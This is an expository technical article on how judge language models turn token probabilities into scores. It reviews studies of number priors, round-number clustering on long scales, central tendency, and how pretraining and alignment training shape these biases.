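# Numeric token biases in language models that score other models' outputs

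## How a judge model produces a score

A judge model is a language model that scores text, usually text from another language model, a practice commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge". Researchers use judge models to compare chatbots and to grade summaries or translations, and developers use the scores as training rewards. Human ratings are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap, need a reference text for every item.

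Most judge models answer with a number on a short scale, such as 1 to 5. Language models tend to give some numbers more probability than others, regardless of the text they are scoring. This tendency is the number prior. How much it distorts a result depends on the steps between the prompt and the reported number.

### The prompt

A judge model's prompt contains the text to score, the quality to assess, and the lowest and highest permitted scores. It often also contains a rubric that says what each score means. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) has judge models rate the helpfulness of a chatbot's response from 0 to 4. Its rubric reserves 4 for a response that "perfectly and comprehensively addresses the user's prompt" and 0 for an irrelevant or failed one, with a line for each score in between. The user's request,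 the response, and the words "Helpfulness (0-4):" follow the rubric. The model then outputs the score.

Some prompts give the judge much less guidance. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) has the judge give an integer from 1 to 9. Its prompt lists qualities to consider, such as accuracy and depth, but doesn't explain how a 6 differs from a 7.

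When a judge model uses a full rubric, the numbers should only be labels for the rubric's descriptions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, state this as the assumption behind all rubric-based scoring. Under this assumption, if the rubric assigned "excellent" to 1 instead of 5, a sound judge would output 1 for a response it would otherwise have scored 5. A number prior breaks the assumption because it makes the judge favor certain numbers regardless of their descriptions.

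### From logits to probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol such as a digit. Before each token it computes a raw value, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits that matter here are those at the score position, just after "Helpfulness (0-4):" in the example, and among them only those of the score tokens, "0" to "4". (A score such as 85 may take more than one token, a complication for a later section.)

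Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, plotted these values for three Qwen2.5 judges. The largest logit was about 25 in the model with 3 billion parameters, 30 in the one with 7 billion and 34 in the one with 14 billion. That does not make the largest model the most certain, since only the differences between logits count. The softmax function, here restricted to the permitted scores, turns them into probabilities:

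$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\ell(y)}}{\sum_{k\in S}e^{\ell(k)}}$$

Here $x$ is the whole prompt including the text, $S$ is the set of permitted scores and $\ell(y)$ is the logit of score $y$. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor of $e^{10}$ cancels. A gap of 0.405 between the logits of two score tokens always gives odds of about 3 to 2, since $e^{0.405}\approx 1.5$.

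An ordinary softmax has the entire vocabulary in the denominator. Restricting it to the permitted scores is equivalent to taking the ordinary probabilities of those scores and rescaling them to add up to 1, which is how *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.32 and "4" a probability of 0.48, with the remaining 0.20 on words and punctuation, the restricted values are 0.4 and 0.6. The rescaling hides how much probability lay elsewhere, so a model that was about to write a refusal, with only 2% of its probability on digits, yields a distribution that looks just as orderly.

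When a judge model writes an explanation before its score, the evaluator has to find the score's position in the output. Wang and colleagues look for a fixed output format. If they don't find one, they use the last position where the score tokens hold more than half of the probability, and if no position qualifies, they record the minimum score of 1. Different tokens can express the same answer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which deals with YES/NO verdicts, adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express each verdict before rescaling. The probabilities of a digit with and without a leading space should be added in the same way. Commercial interfaces may return only part of the distribution. The one in that study returned the 20 most probable tokens, so an unlikely score can be missing from the sum.

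Temperature, the number that divides all logits before the softmax, also affects the score. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, so at temperature 0.5, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.31 and 0.69. Wang and colleagues use temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### The mode score and the expected score

The distribution still has to become one number. The mode score is the single most probable score:

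$$\hat y_{\text{mode}}=\arg\max_{y\in S}\,p(y\mid x)$$

The expected score is the average of the permitted scores, each weighted by its probability:

$$\hat y_{\text{exp}}=\sum_{y\in S} y\;p(y\mid x)$$

Suppose a judge model gives one text $P(3)=0.4$ and $P(4)=0.6$. The mode score is 4, and the expected score is $3\times 0.4+4\times 0.6=3.6$. If another text gets $P(4)=0.6$ and $P(5)=0.4$, its mode score is also 4, but its expected score is 4.4. The two texts tie on mode score, but their expected scores differ by 0.8 points.

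Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the mode score can be read from the model's text alone. This makes it the natural choice when a provider withholds probabilities, but it is also common when they are available. For instance, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) runs 17 open-weight judges deterministically and keeps the first valid integer from 1 to 5 in the output.

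Probability weighting became widely known through G-Eval, a scoring method from Microsoft. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons for it. On some tasks, one digit usually dominated the scores, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Models also returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. They tested probability weighting on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with human ratings. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, weighting raised the average Spearman rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401. With GPT-4, the gain was small, from 0.502 to 0.514.

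The expected score also did better in most later comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured how often four judge models picked the response people preferred from a pair, and the expected score was more accurate than the mode score in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain much of the gap. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9 without an explanation, the mode score tied on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set, and the expected score was right on 72% of those ties. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mode score tied on 35% of the pairs, and the expected score was right on 69% of them.

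The advantage shrinks when the judge model reasons in writing first, because the explanation has largely determined the score by the time the model reaches the score position. In the same study, explanations cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the distribution is that narrow, the two readings give nearly the same score.

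Without access to token probabilities, a researcher can estimate the expected score by sampling. GPT-4 did not reveal these probabilities in 2023, so G-Eval drew 20 answers at temperature 1 and used their frequencies instead. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) averages ten answers at temperature 0.7. Sampling adds noise, and for the distribution with an expected score of 3.6, the average of 20 draws would typically be off by about 0.11.

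Expected scores are now routine in some safety research. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rate how harmful or benign a model's answers are from 0 to 100, and takes the probability-weighted average over the number tokens. This calculation treats the steps between scores as equal, so that going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 4 to 5, but few rubrics ensure that they are.

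### The number prior as a factor

A simple model separates what the text contributes to a score from what the number itself contributes:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\text{evidence}(y\mid x)\times\text{prior}(y)$$

The evidence term is the distribution the judge model would produce if it had no preference among numbers. The prior term is the same for every text. The product of the two terms becomes a sum on the logit scale, so a number prior acts like a fixed amount added to or subtracted from each score token's logit.

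The idea comes from work on multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave models 1,000 questions whose correct answers were split equally among A, B, C and D. Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. They modelled the observed probability of a letter as the model's prior for that letter times its belief about the option's content, divided by a normalising constant.

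Under this model, a number prior shifts the expected score most when the judge model is uncertain. Suppose the evidence in a text is split evenly between 3 and 4, and the prior favours 4 over 3 by 3 to 2. Then $P(3)=0.4$ and $P(4)=0.6$, so the expected score moves from 3.5 to 3.6. If the evidence is 95% for 3, the same prior moves the expected score only from 3.05 to about 3.07. The mode score stays the same unless the prior changes which score is most probable, and then it jumps a whole point. With this prior, it would move from 3 to 4 if the evidence were 55 to 45 in favour of 3.

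The probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 in this calculation could come from even evidence and a tilted prior, or from evidence that leans towards 4 and an even prior. We can't distinguish these cases from a single judgement. Estimating the prior requires a further experiment, such as changing the text while keeping the prompt, or removing the text.

The formula makes the fairly strict simplifying assumption that $\text{prior}(y)$ depends only on the number. Zheng and colleagues let the prior for a letter depend on the question. Asato and colleagues tested a similar assumption by asking judge models for random numbers, with and without a description of the scoring task before the request. The description changed the distribution of numbers considerably, and so did the score range for some models. It is safer to assume a separate prior for each combination of model, task and range.

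A judge's prior may vary with the text. Sato and colleagues studied four judges on English–German translation, and three of them gave their most common score more often when the sentences were more fluent. This could also be because fluent translations resemble each other in quality.

### A number prior is not a base rate

A good judge model's scores should reflect the base rate, which is the share of texts that deserve each score. If 70% of a batch deserves a 4 and the judge gives a 4 to 70% of the texts, its totals are not suspicious. But if it still gives a 4 to 70% of the next batch, where only 20% deserve one, at least half of all the scores in that batch are wrong.

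Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*, describe the distinction using two distributions over labels. $p(y)$ is the model's average distribution across inputs, and $q(y)$ is the distribution in the data. To correct a mismatch, they divide the model's probabilities by $p(y)$ and multiply them by $q(y)$. Since $q(y)$ is hard to know from a few examples, they follow earlier work and assume that every label is equally common. That assumption is often false for quality scores. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses on a scale from 0 to 4, Asato and colleagues found that each score was more common than the one below it.

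On the same responses, four of their five judge models gave most texts a 3. The base rate cannot justify these scores, but they don't prove a number prior either, because a judge model that applies the rubric more strictly than the human raters would produce the same pattern. The random-number test showed little preference for 3 in this setting. Comparing several datasets is more informative, because scores that reflected the base rate would change with the texts. Sato and colleagues scored translations in seven language pairs with quite different distributions of human ratings. In five of them, the instruction-tuned judges' scores clustered in much the same way.

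A number prior can make a judge model look more skilled than it is. If the model favours the number that human raters use most in one dataset, its agreement with them may be high on that dataset and fall on the next.

### Measures of agreement and concentration

Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how closely judge scores and human scores follow a straight line. Rank correlation compares only how the two sets of scores order the texts. Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version counts the pairs of texts that both sets put in the same order and subtracts the number they put in opposite order. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between judge scores and human scores.

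These measures can disagree. A judge that scores every text exactly one point too high has perfect correlations but a mean squared error of 1. Ties also complicate rank correlation. In the G-Eval experiments with GPT-4, dropping the probabilities lowered Spearman's correlation but raised Kendall's from 0.418 to 0.446. G-Eval attributes the rise to the many tied scores and does not count it as better judging.

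Kurtosis is calculated from a single set of scores, without human ratings. It is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and Sato and colleagues use it to measure how strongly scores concentrate on one value. By the usual convention, a bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. A hundred scores made up of ninety-eight 8s, one 7 and one 9 have a kurtosis of 47, while an even split between two values gives -2, so kurtosis can't detect a judge that overuses two numbers equally. It also doesn't account for how often each score is deserved, so it is still 47 if all ninety-eight translations scored 8 deserve an 8.

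## Which numbers models favour

The simplest test for a number prior is to ask a model for a random number, because when the model has no text to judge, a preference for one score over another can't reflect quality. Without a prior, each number from 1 to 5 would have a probability of 0.2, and none of the models below comes close to that.

Two kinds of evidence are closer to the real use of judge models than random-number tests are: the scores that judge models give to actual texts, and the numbers that models choose on long scales such as 0 to 100. The results differ so much across the three settings that a preference in one is a poor guide to the others.

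### Random-number prompts

Asato and colleagues began with a single instruction, a request for a random integer between the lowest and highest permitted scores. They had ChatGPT-o3 write 100 paraphrases of it and kept the ten with the lowest perplexity, a measure that is low when a model predicts a text well. Their estimate of the number prior averages the probabilities of the permitted numbers, rescaled to add up to 1, over these prompts:

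$$P_{\text{random}}(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{p(y\mid x_i)}{\sum_{k\in S}p(k\mid x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, $T$ is the number of prompts and $S$ is the set of permitted scores. If "4" gets a rescaled probability of 0.5 after one paraphrase and 0.3 after another, the estimate from those two prompts is 0.4. Averaging makes the estimate depend less on any one wording. Ten prompts seem to be enough, since all 100 gave nearly the same distributions.

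The five models tested had different preferences. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B, which was fine-tuned for judging, favoured the highest numbers. Gemma-2-9B favoured both ends of the range. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B tended to choose 1, but their distributions on the 1 to 5 scale differed from those on the 0 to 4 and 0 to 5 scales.

The size of these preferences is harder to interpret than their direction. Asato and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 in all their experiments. If the averaged probabilities were calculated at that temperature, they exaggerate the prior, because odds of 3 to 2 at temperature 1 become about 7.6 to 1 at temperature 0.2.

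*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025), an earlier and much larger test, used sampled answers instead of probabilities. It collected 75,600 answers from six models, using seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures. With a Spanish prompt and a range of 1 to 5, every model chose 3 most often, and only DeepSeek-R1 ever chose an end of the range, giving 5 in about 1% of its answers. Language affected some models' choices. Gemini 2.0, for example, mostly chose 1 when the prompt was in Japanese.

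When choosing a number from 1 to 10, most models chose 7 most often. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose it in roughly 80% of their answers. There were a few exceptions, such as Llama 3.1, which chose 8 most often in Chinese and Russian. Raising the temperature often had little effect, and Gemini 2.0 still answered 7 every time at temperature 2 when prompted in English. For numbers from 1 to 100, common choices included 37, 42, 47 and 73.

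Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B but got different results. Asato and colleagues found a preference for the highest numbers, while Coronado-Blázquez found mostly 3s on the range 1 to 5. The studies differ in wording, in language and in whether they read probabilities or counted answers. Neither tested which of these differences matters, but the result of a random-number test depends on more than the model.

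Coronado-Blázquez points out that people make similar choices, tending to pick 3 or 4 from 1 to 5 and 7 from 1 to 10. In an informal survey of 200,000 people choosing from 1 to 100, numbers containing a 7 were popular and multiples of ten were the least popular. A model that has learned from human text may therefore produce numbers that people consider random. This habit may not carry over to scoring, where a multiple of ten is a natural answer.

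Asato and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, because Llama and Qwen favoured different random numbers but were both among the four judges that gave most of the HelpSteer2 responses a 3.

### The scores judge models give

Repeated scores are stronger evidence of a number bias when people scored the same texts differently. Fujinuma compared judge models with human raters on the coherence of the SummEval summaries, shifting a five-point scale between 0–4 and 3–7. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters mostly gave a 4, while the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters mostly gave a 2, the lowest possible score.

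The result for the smallest Qwen model is largely an artefact. When an output contained no readable number, Fujinuma recorded the lowest permitted score, which was 2 on this range. That happened for 1,406 of the model's 1,440 summaries. The 7-billion model had no unreadable outputs, so it did output the 2s recorded for it. The smaller Llama model gave no readable number for 24% of the summaries, but those were recorded as 2s, so they can't explain its 4s.

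Fujinuma also plotted the logits of the score tokens on the 0–4 version, which avoids the problem of unreadable outputs. In the 3-billion and 7-billion Qwen models, 2 had the highest logit, whereas the most common human score was 3. The logit of 3 rose with model size. The 14-billion model came closer to the human scores, although some of the preference for 2 remained.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested larger judges on BiGGen Bench and FLASK, two collections of model responses with human scores. Each judge received a rubric, wrote feedback, and then gave an integer from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses. Mistral-Small-24B gave more 4s than the human raters did. GPT-4o also favoured 4, but its scores were closer to the human ones.

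These tendencies could come from lenient judging rather than a bias towards certain numbers. Most judges' overall score distributions changed little when Li and colleagues replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. This suggests leniency, because a preference for the token "5" could not affect scores on a scale from E to A.

Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, seems to favour the digit 2 itself, or to carry over its meaning from more familiar scales. Leniency or strictness should put the same summaries at about the same level on any five-point scale, but a 2 is the middle level on 0–4 and the lowest on 2–6.

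### Round numbers on long scales

Judge models use only a small part of a scale from 1 to 100, although it allows much finer distinctions than a five-point scale. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, collected 64,000 scores for news summaries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most were between 70 and 100, and the models almost never used the numbers from 1 to 60. Scores such as 90 and 95 were far more common than neighbours such as 92, with smaller peaks at other multiples of five, including 75 and 85.

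In the most detailed study of this clustering, *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked models to answer questions and then state their confidence in their own answers as an integer. The study shows how models use long numerical scales, but confidence differs from quality, so the results don't show which score a judge would give to another model's text.

They tested six models on general knowledge questions from MMLU, mathematics problems from GSM8K, and questions from TruthfulQA that tempt models into common misconceptions. The prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty. The results for the 0–100 scale, averaged over the three datasets, were:

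| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Share of top three values | Different values used | Accuracy at most common value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
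| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

Three values covered between 78.2% and 92.1% of the answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Between 88.7% and 96.5% of the reports were multiples of five, which make up only 21% of the scale. Qwen3-30B was right only 71% of the time when it reported a confidence of 100, so high accuracy doesn't justify the favourites.

The clustering also appears in the token probabilities. Dai and Wang examined the five most probable tokens at the point where two of the models state their confidence on MMLU questions. Multiples of five held 92.4% of the probability for LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. Using the expected score instead of the most probable one would produce values between the favourites, but the favourites would still largely determine the average. Sampling doesn't remove the preference either. At temperature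 1, 88.1% of GPT-5.2's reports on MMLU were still multiples of five, down from 94.2% at temperature 0.

#### What happens on other scales

Dai and Wang then changed the scale and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure is called meta-d′. It divides the reports into high and low confidence at a cut-off and compares two rates:

$$\text{meta-}d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

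$H$ is the share of correct answers with high confidence, and $F$ is the share of wrong answers with high confidence. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. If a model is highly confident in 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, meta-d′ is about 1.37. If the two shares are equal, meta-d′ is 0, and confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

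They also divide meta-d′ by a second measure, d′, to get an efficiency ratio. A ratio of 1 is supposed to mean that the confidence reports capture all the available information about correctness. But their d′ also comes from the confidence reports, with a different cut-off, so it isn't an independent standard.

The average efficiency ratio was highest on a scale from 0 to 20. These averages include a seventh model, Llama-3-8B:

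| Scale | Average efficiency ratio |
|---|---:|
| 0–5 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 |

Every model had higher efficiency on the 0–20 scale than on 0–100, with gains from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed. The models also spread their reports more widely on the shorter scale. GPT-5.2's share of multiples of five on MMLU fell from 94.2% to 61.3%, still far above the 24% expected if it used all 21 values equally. The efficiency gain was the same at three temperatures for the two models tested. For GPT-5.2, it also persisted after a change of role in the prompt and a reversal of the scale's labels.

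Dai and Wang recommend the 0–20 scale, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the clustering. They rescale every report to run from 0 to 1 and set the cut-off for high confidence at 0.9 or 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.9, only a 5 counts as high confidence on the 0–5 scale, while every number from 91 up counts on the 0–100 scale. LLaMA-4's most common answer, 90, falls just below this range, and GPT-5.2's, 95, falls within it. Some of the difference between scales may therefore come from where the cut-off falls among the most common answers.

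The second measure has a similar problem. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. With groups of equal width, GPT-5.2's error on MMLU was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With groups containing equal numbers of answers, the errors were 0.051 and 0.048, so most of the 0–20 scale's advantage disappeared. The same happened with LLaMA-4-Maverick.

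Raising the lower end of the scale to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered the efficiency ratio for every model. GPT-5.2 fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B from 0.62 to 0.43. The models didn't spread their answers over the new range. For Qwen3-30B, the middle 90% of reports covered only 3.1% of it, or little more than one point. The cut-off between high and low confidence probably also contributes to the fall in efficiency. A report of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but only 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so the same answer can change from high to low confidence.

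The models still preferred round numbers on irregular scales, but less strongly. On 0–73, 7–79 and 14–86, between 68.5% and 82.6% of reports were multiples of five. On 3–38, the share was at least 58.3% for every model, although only seven of the 36 permitted values are multiples of five. The models also went outside this scale more often, with between 8.6% and 21.2% of their reports beyond its limits by more than 5% of its width.

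On a scale from 0 to 97, the efficiency ratio fell slightly, by 0.02, for all six models, which Dai and Wang take as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had answered 100 in most cases, moved to other round numbers, and 93.8% of its reports on the new scale were permitted multiples of five.

### Do models favour the midpoint?

Human raters often avoid the ends of a scale, a habit that psychologists call central tendency bias. It would be natural for judge models to have picked it up. If they were drawn to the midpoint itself, their favourite score would move with the range. Mostly, it doesn't sit in the middle to begin with:

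| Judge model | Score range | Midpoint | Favoured score | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0–4 | 2 | 2 | Fujinuma |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2–6 | 4 | 2 | Fujinuma |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2–6 | 4 | 4 | Fujinuma |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B | 0–4 | 2 | 3 | Asato and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, Mistral-Small-24B | 1–5 | 3 | 4 | Li and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1–5 | 3 | 5 | Li and colleagues |
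| Four judges after alignment training | 0–9 | 4.5 | about 8 | Sato and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1–100 | 50.5 | 90 and 95 | Stureborg and colleagues |

Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest counterexample to midpoint anchoring, because it favours 2 on both 0–4 and 2–6, where the midpoint is 4. Llama's preference for 4 on 2–6 could reflect either the midpoint or a preference for the digit 4, and one range can't separate the two explanations. On 0–4, in a different task, the same Llama model favoured 3, which neither explanation predicts. The best support for midpoint anchoring is G-Eval's 2023 observation that 3 often dominated on a scale of 1 to 5.

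Most of the favoured numbers are in the upper part of the range, often one step below the top. Some of these high scores are probably deserved, since modern systems rarely produce terrible summaries or translations. A fairer test of central tendency needs a set of items in which each score is deserved equally often.

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) built such a set in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, but with images instead of text. In the clock drawing test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing a given time. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers selected 100 drawings for each score except 0, which had only 97. They then gave several models the drawings and a rubric.

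The models avoided the ends of the 0 to 5 scale, but the scores they overused were mainly 1s and 4s rather than 2s and 3s. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a rater who misjudges a 5 can only score it too low, and one who misjudges a 0 can only score it too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model that they had trained on human-scored drawings. Errors towards the centre made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's. The 8.4-point difference is much smaller than GPT-5's results at the ends might suggest.

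They argue that GPT-5 could give a 5 but was reluctant to, because it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one, and a fixed reluctance would lower both numbers without making 5s more common among the worse drawings. GPT-5 apparently couldn't tell the two groups apart. Reluctance is more plausible at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved it and to only 2% of those that deserved a 1.

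Putting 30 scored drawings in the prompt raised the share of 5s that GPT-5 recognised from 22% to 52%, but its accuracy on the 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. When the researchers removed the clinical language from the prompt, GPT-5 recognised just 5% of the 5s, so medical caution doesn't seem to be why it recognised so few.

The evidence therefore suggests that models somewhat avoid the ends of the scale, at least in this clinical task, but not that they generally favour the midpoint. Not all models avoid the ends, either. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the responses it judged, and two of Dai and Wang's models reported a confidence of 100 more often than all other values combined.

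## How training creates the preference

A language model learns in two stages, and either could make it favor certain numbers. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge body of text in which some digits are more common than others. Alignment training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which tends to make its answers less varied.

If the preference comes from pretraining, a base model, which has had no alignment training, should already favour the same numbers as its aligned version. The preference should instead appear or grow during alignment training if that is the source.

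### Small digits in pretraining text

In many collections of real-world numbers, such as populations and prices, small leading digits are the most common. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit $d$:

$$P(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

In quantities that range over several orders of magnitude, about 30% of values begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. A town growing at a steady percentage rate takes much longer to go from 10,000 to 20,000 people than from 90,000 to 100,000, so its population begins with 1 for longer than it begins with 9.

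Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, looked for this pattern first in training text and then in models' answers. The digits in Olmo-mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte pretraining corpus, closely followed Benford's law. To test the models, they assembled seven kinds of problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating functions, finding roots to the nearest whole number, linear equations, and continuing number sequences. They balanced the problems so that every digit from 0 to 9 was equally common in the correct answers.

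All six open models tested produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, compared with 10% in an even distribution. The skew was stronger in the mistakes, where the first wrong digit roughly followed Benford's law. This would be expected from a prior, which has the most influence when the model is uncertain.

Shao and colleagues looked for the source of the skew with the logit lens, a technique that converts a network's internal state after each layer into token probabilities. On problems where the model was uncertain, 1 became the most probable token only in the last few layers. In those layers, the skew followed the output of the feed-forward blocks much more closely than the output of the attention blocks. Feed-forward blocks process each position in the text separately, while attention blocks bring in information from other positions.

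They then scored each feed-forward neuron by how strongly it favours each digit. These scores, added up over the network, had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the corpus. But that correlation is based on at most ten digits, and any two series that fall steadily from 1 to 9 will correlate strongly.

Finally, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured 1, but only while the model was writing digits. The share of 1s fell for all four models on all four tasks reported. In Mistral-7B's answers about roots, it fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in four, and never changed by more than 1.5 points. On linear equations, the change corrected 5% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, so more than 4% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong.

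These neurons clearly help produce the 1s. The evidence that they cause the mistakes is weaker, because almost any disturbance to a network will turn some wrong answers into right ones. Shao and colleagues also don't claim that the corpus caused the bias. Showing that would require an experiment that changes the training data.

### From arithmetic to scores

A judge that followed Benford's law would score harshly. On a scale from 1 to 5, it would give 39% of texts a 1 and 10% a 5. Most judge models instead favour scores in the upper part of the range. There is also little reason to expect ratings in the pretraining text to follow the law, because a five-point scale doesn't span orders of magnitude. The numbers that follow words like "rating" in product reviews are probably more relevant to a judge than digit frequencies in general, but Shao and colleagues did not measure them.

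Base models don't follow Benford's law when choosing numbers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability that models give each integer when asked for a random one. On a range of 1 to 5, base models typically gave 1 only 0.6 times the average probability of 2, 3 and 4. On a range of 1 to 10, the ratio of 1 to the average of 2 through 9 was 0.4. Most base models favoured 3 on the first range and 7 on the second.

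General digit frequencies may still nudge a judge's logits towards small numbers. If so, something stronger usually outweighs them.

### Judge models before and after alignment training

Sato and colleagues tested the second explanation on scoring tasks. They compared four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their aligned versions. The models scored translations in seven language pairs and grammar corrections in three datasets, one English and two Japanese, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each score was the average of ten sampled answers. The base models' score distributions varied by model and language pair, but the aligned versions' scores clustered around 8.

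The change was greatest for English–German translation:

| Model | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Correlation with human scores before | Correlation after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-7B | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Sato and colleagues report 21.05 for the aligned Qwen model in their main table, the same value as Llama's, but 4.21 in two later tables. The 21.05 is almost certainly a copying error.

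The increase was less general than the English–German results suggest. Kurtosis rose in all 12 grammar comparisons but in only 15 of the 28 translation comparisons. In translation, it rose for Gemma in every language pair but for Qwen only in English–German. In a third task, rating word difficulty in nine languages, it rose in 30 of 36 comparisons.

The base models could still have a number prior despite their low kurtosis. Sato and colleagues suggest that these models follow the scoring instructions poorly and so produce nearly random scores. Averaging may also hide a preference. If a judge ignores the text and draws its answers from a fixed distribution, averaging ten answers divides the kurtosis by ten, so even a judge that clearly favours one score could have a kurtosis near 0. The comparison does show that several aligned models return to the same score much more consistently than their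 base versions.

### Why agreement with people can still improve

Despite this clustering of scores, the aligned judges usually agreed better with human raters. Correlation rose in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons and 8 of the 12 grammar comparisons.

Correlation doesn't depend on how much of the scale a judge uses. Suppose three translations are evenly spaced in quality, and an aligned judge gives them average scores of 7.8, 8.0 and 8.2, from worst to best. These scores barely differ, but they correlate perfectly with quality. A base judge that gives the same translations 5, 2 and 6 uses far more of the scale but has a correlation of only 0.24. Averaging ten answers per translation preserves the small differences, since nine 8s and one 7 average 7.9. With a single greedy answer per translation, the aligned judge would probably have given all three an 8.

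Alignment training can therefore both improve a model's judgement and strengthen its number prior. The benefit disappears when the prior leaves too little variation in the scores. Correlations fell in four translation cases, all of them Gemma's, including a drop from 0.33 to 0.08 on English–German.

### Kurtosis as a measure of number bias

Kurtosis doesn't show which number a judge favours. If a judge's scores cluster around 8 and we subtract 6 from each of them, they cluster around 2 with the same kurtosis. Some clustering can also reflect outputs of similar quality. The human scores for English–German had a kurtosis of 1.48, the highest of the seven language pairs but far below Gemma's 128.

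Kurtosis doesn't always reveal the overuse of a single number. A judge that gives an 8 to half of all texts and splits the rest evenly between 7 and 9 has a kurtosis of -1. A judge that uses all ten scores equally has a kurtosis of about -1.2. The two values are almost the same, although the first judge ignores most of the scale. The fall in kurtosis in 13 translation comparisons therefore doesn't mean that the number bias became weaker.

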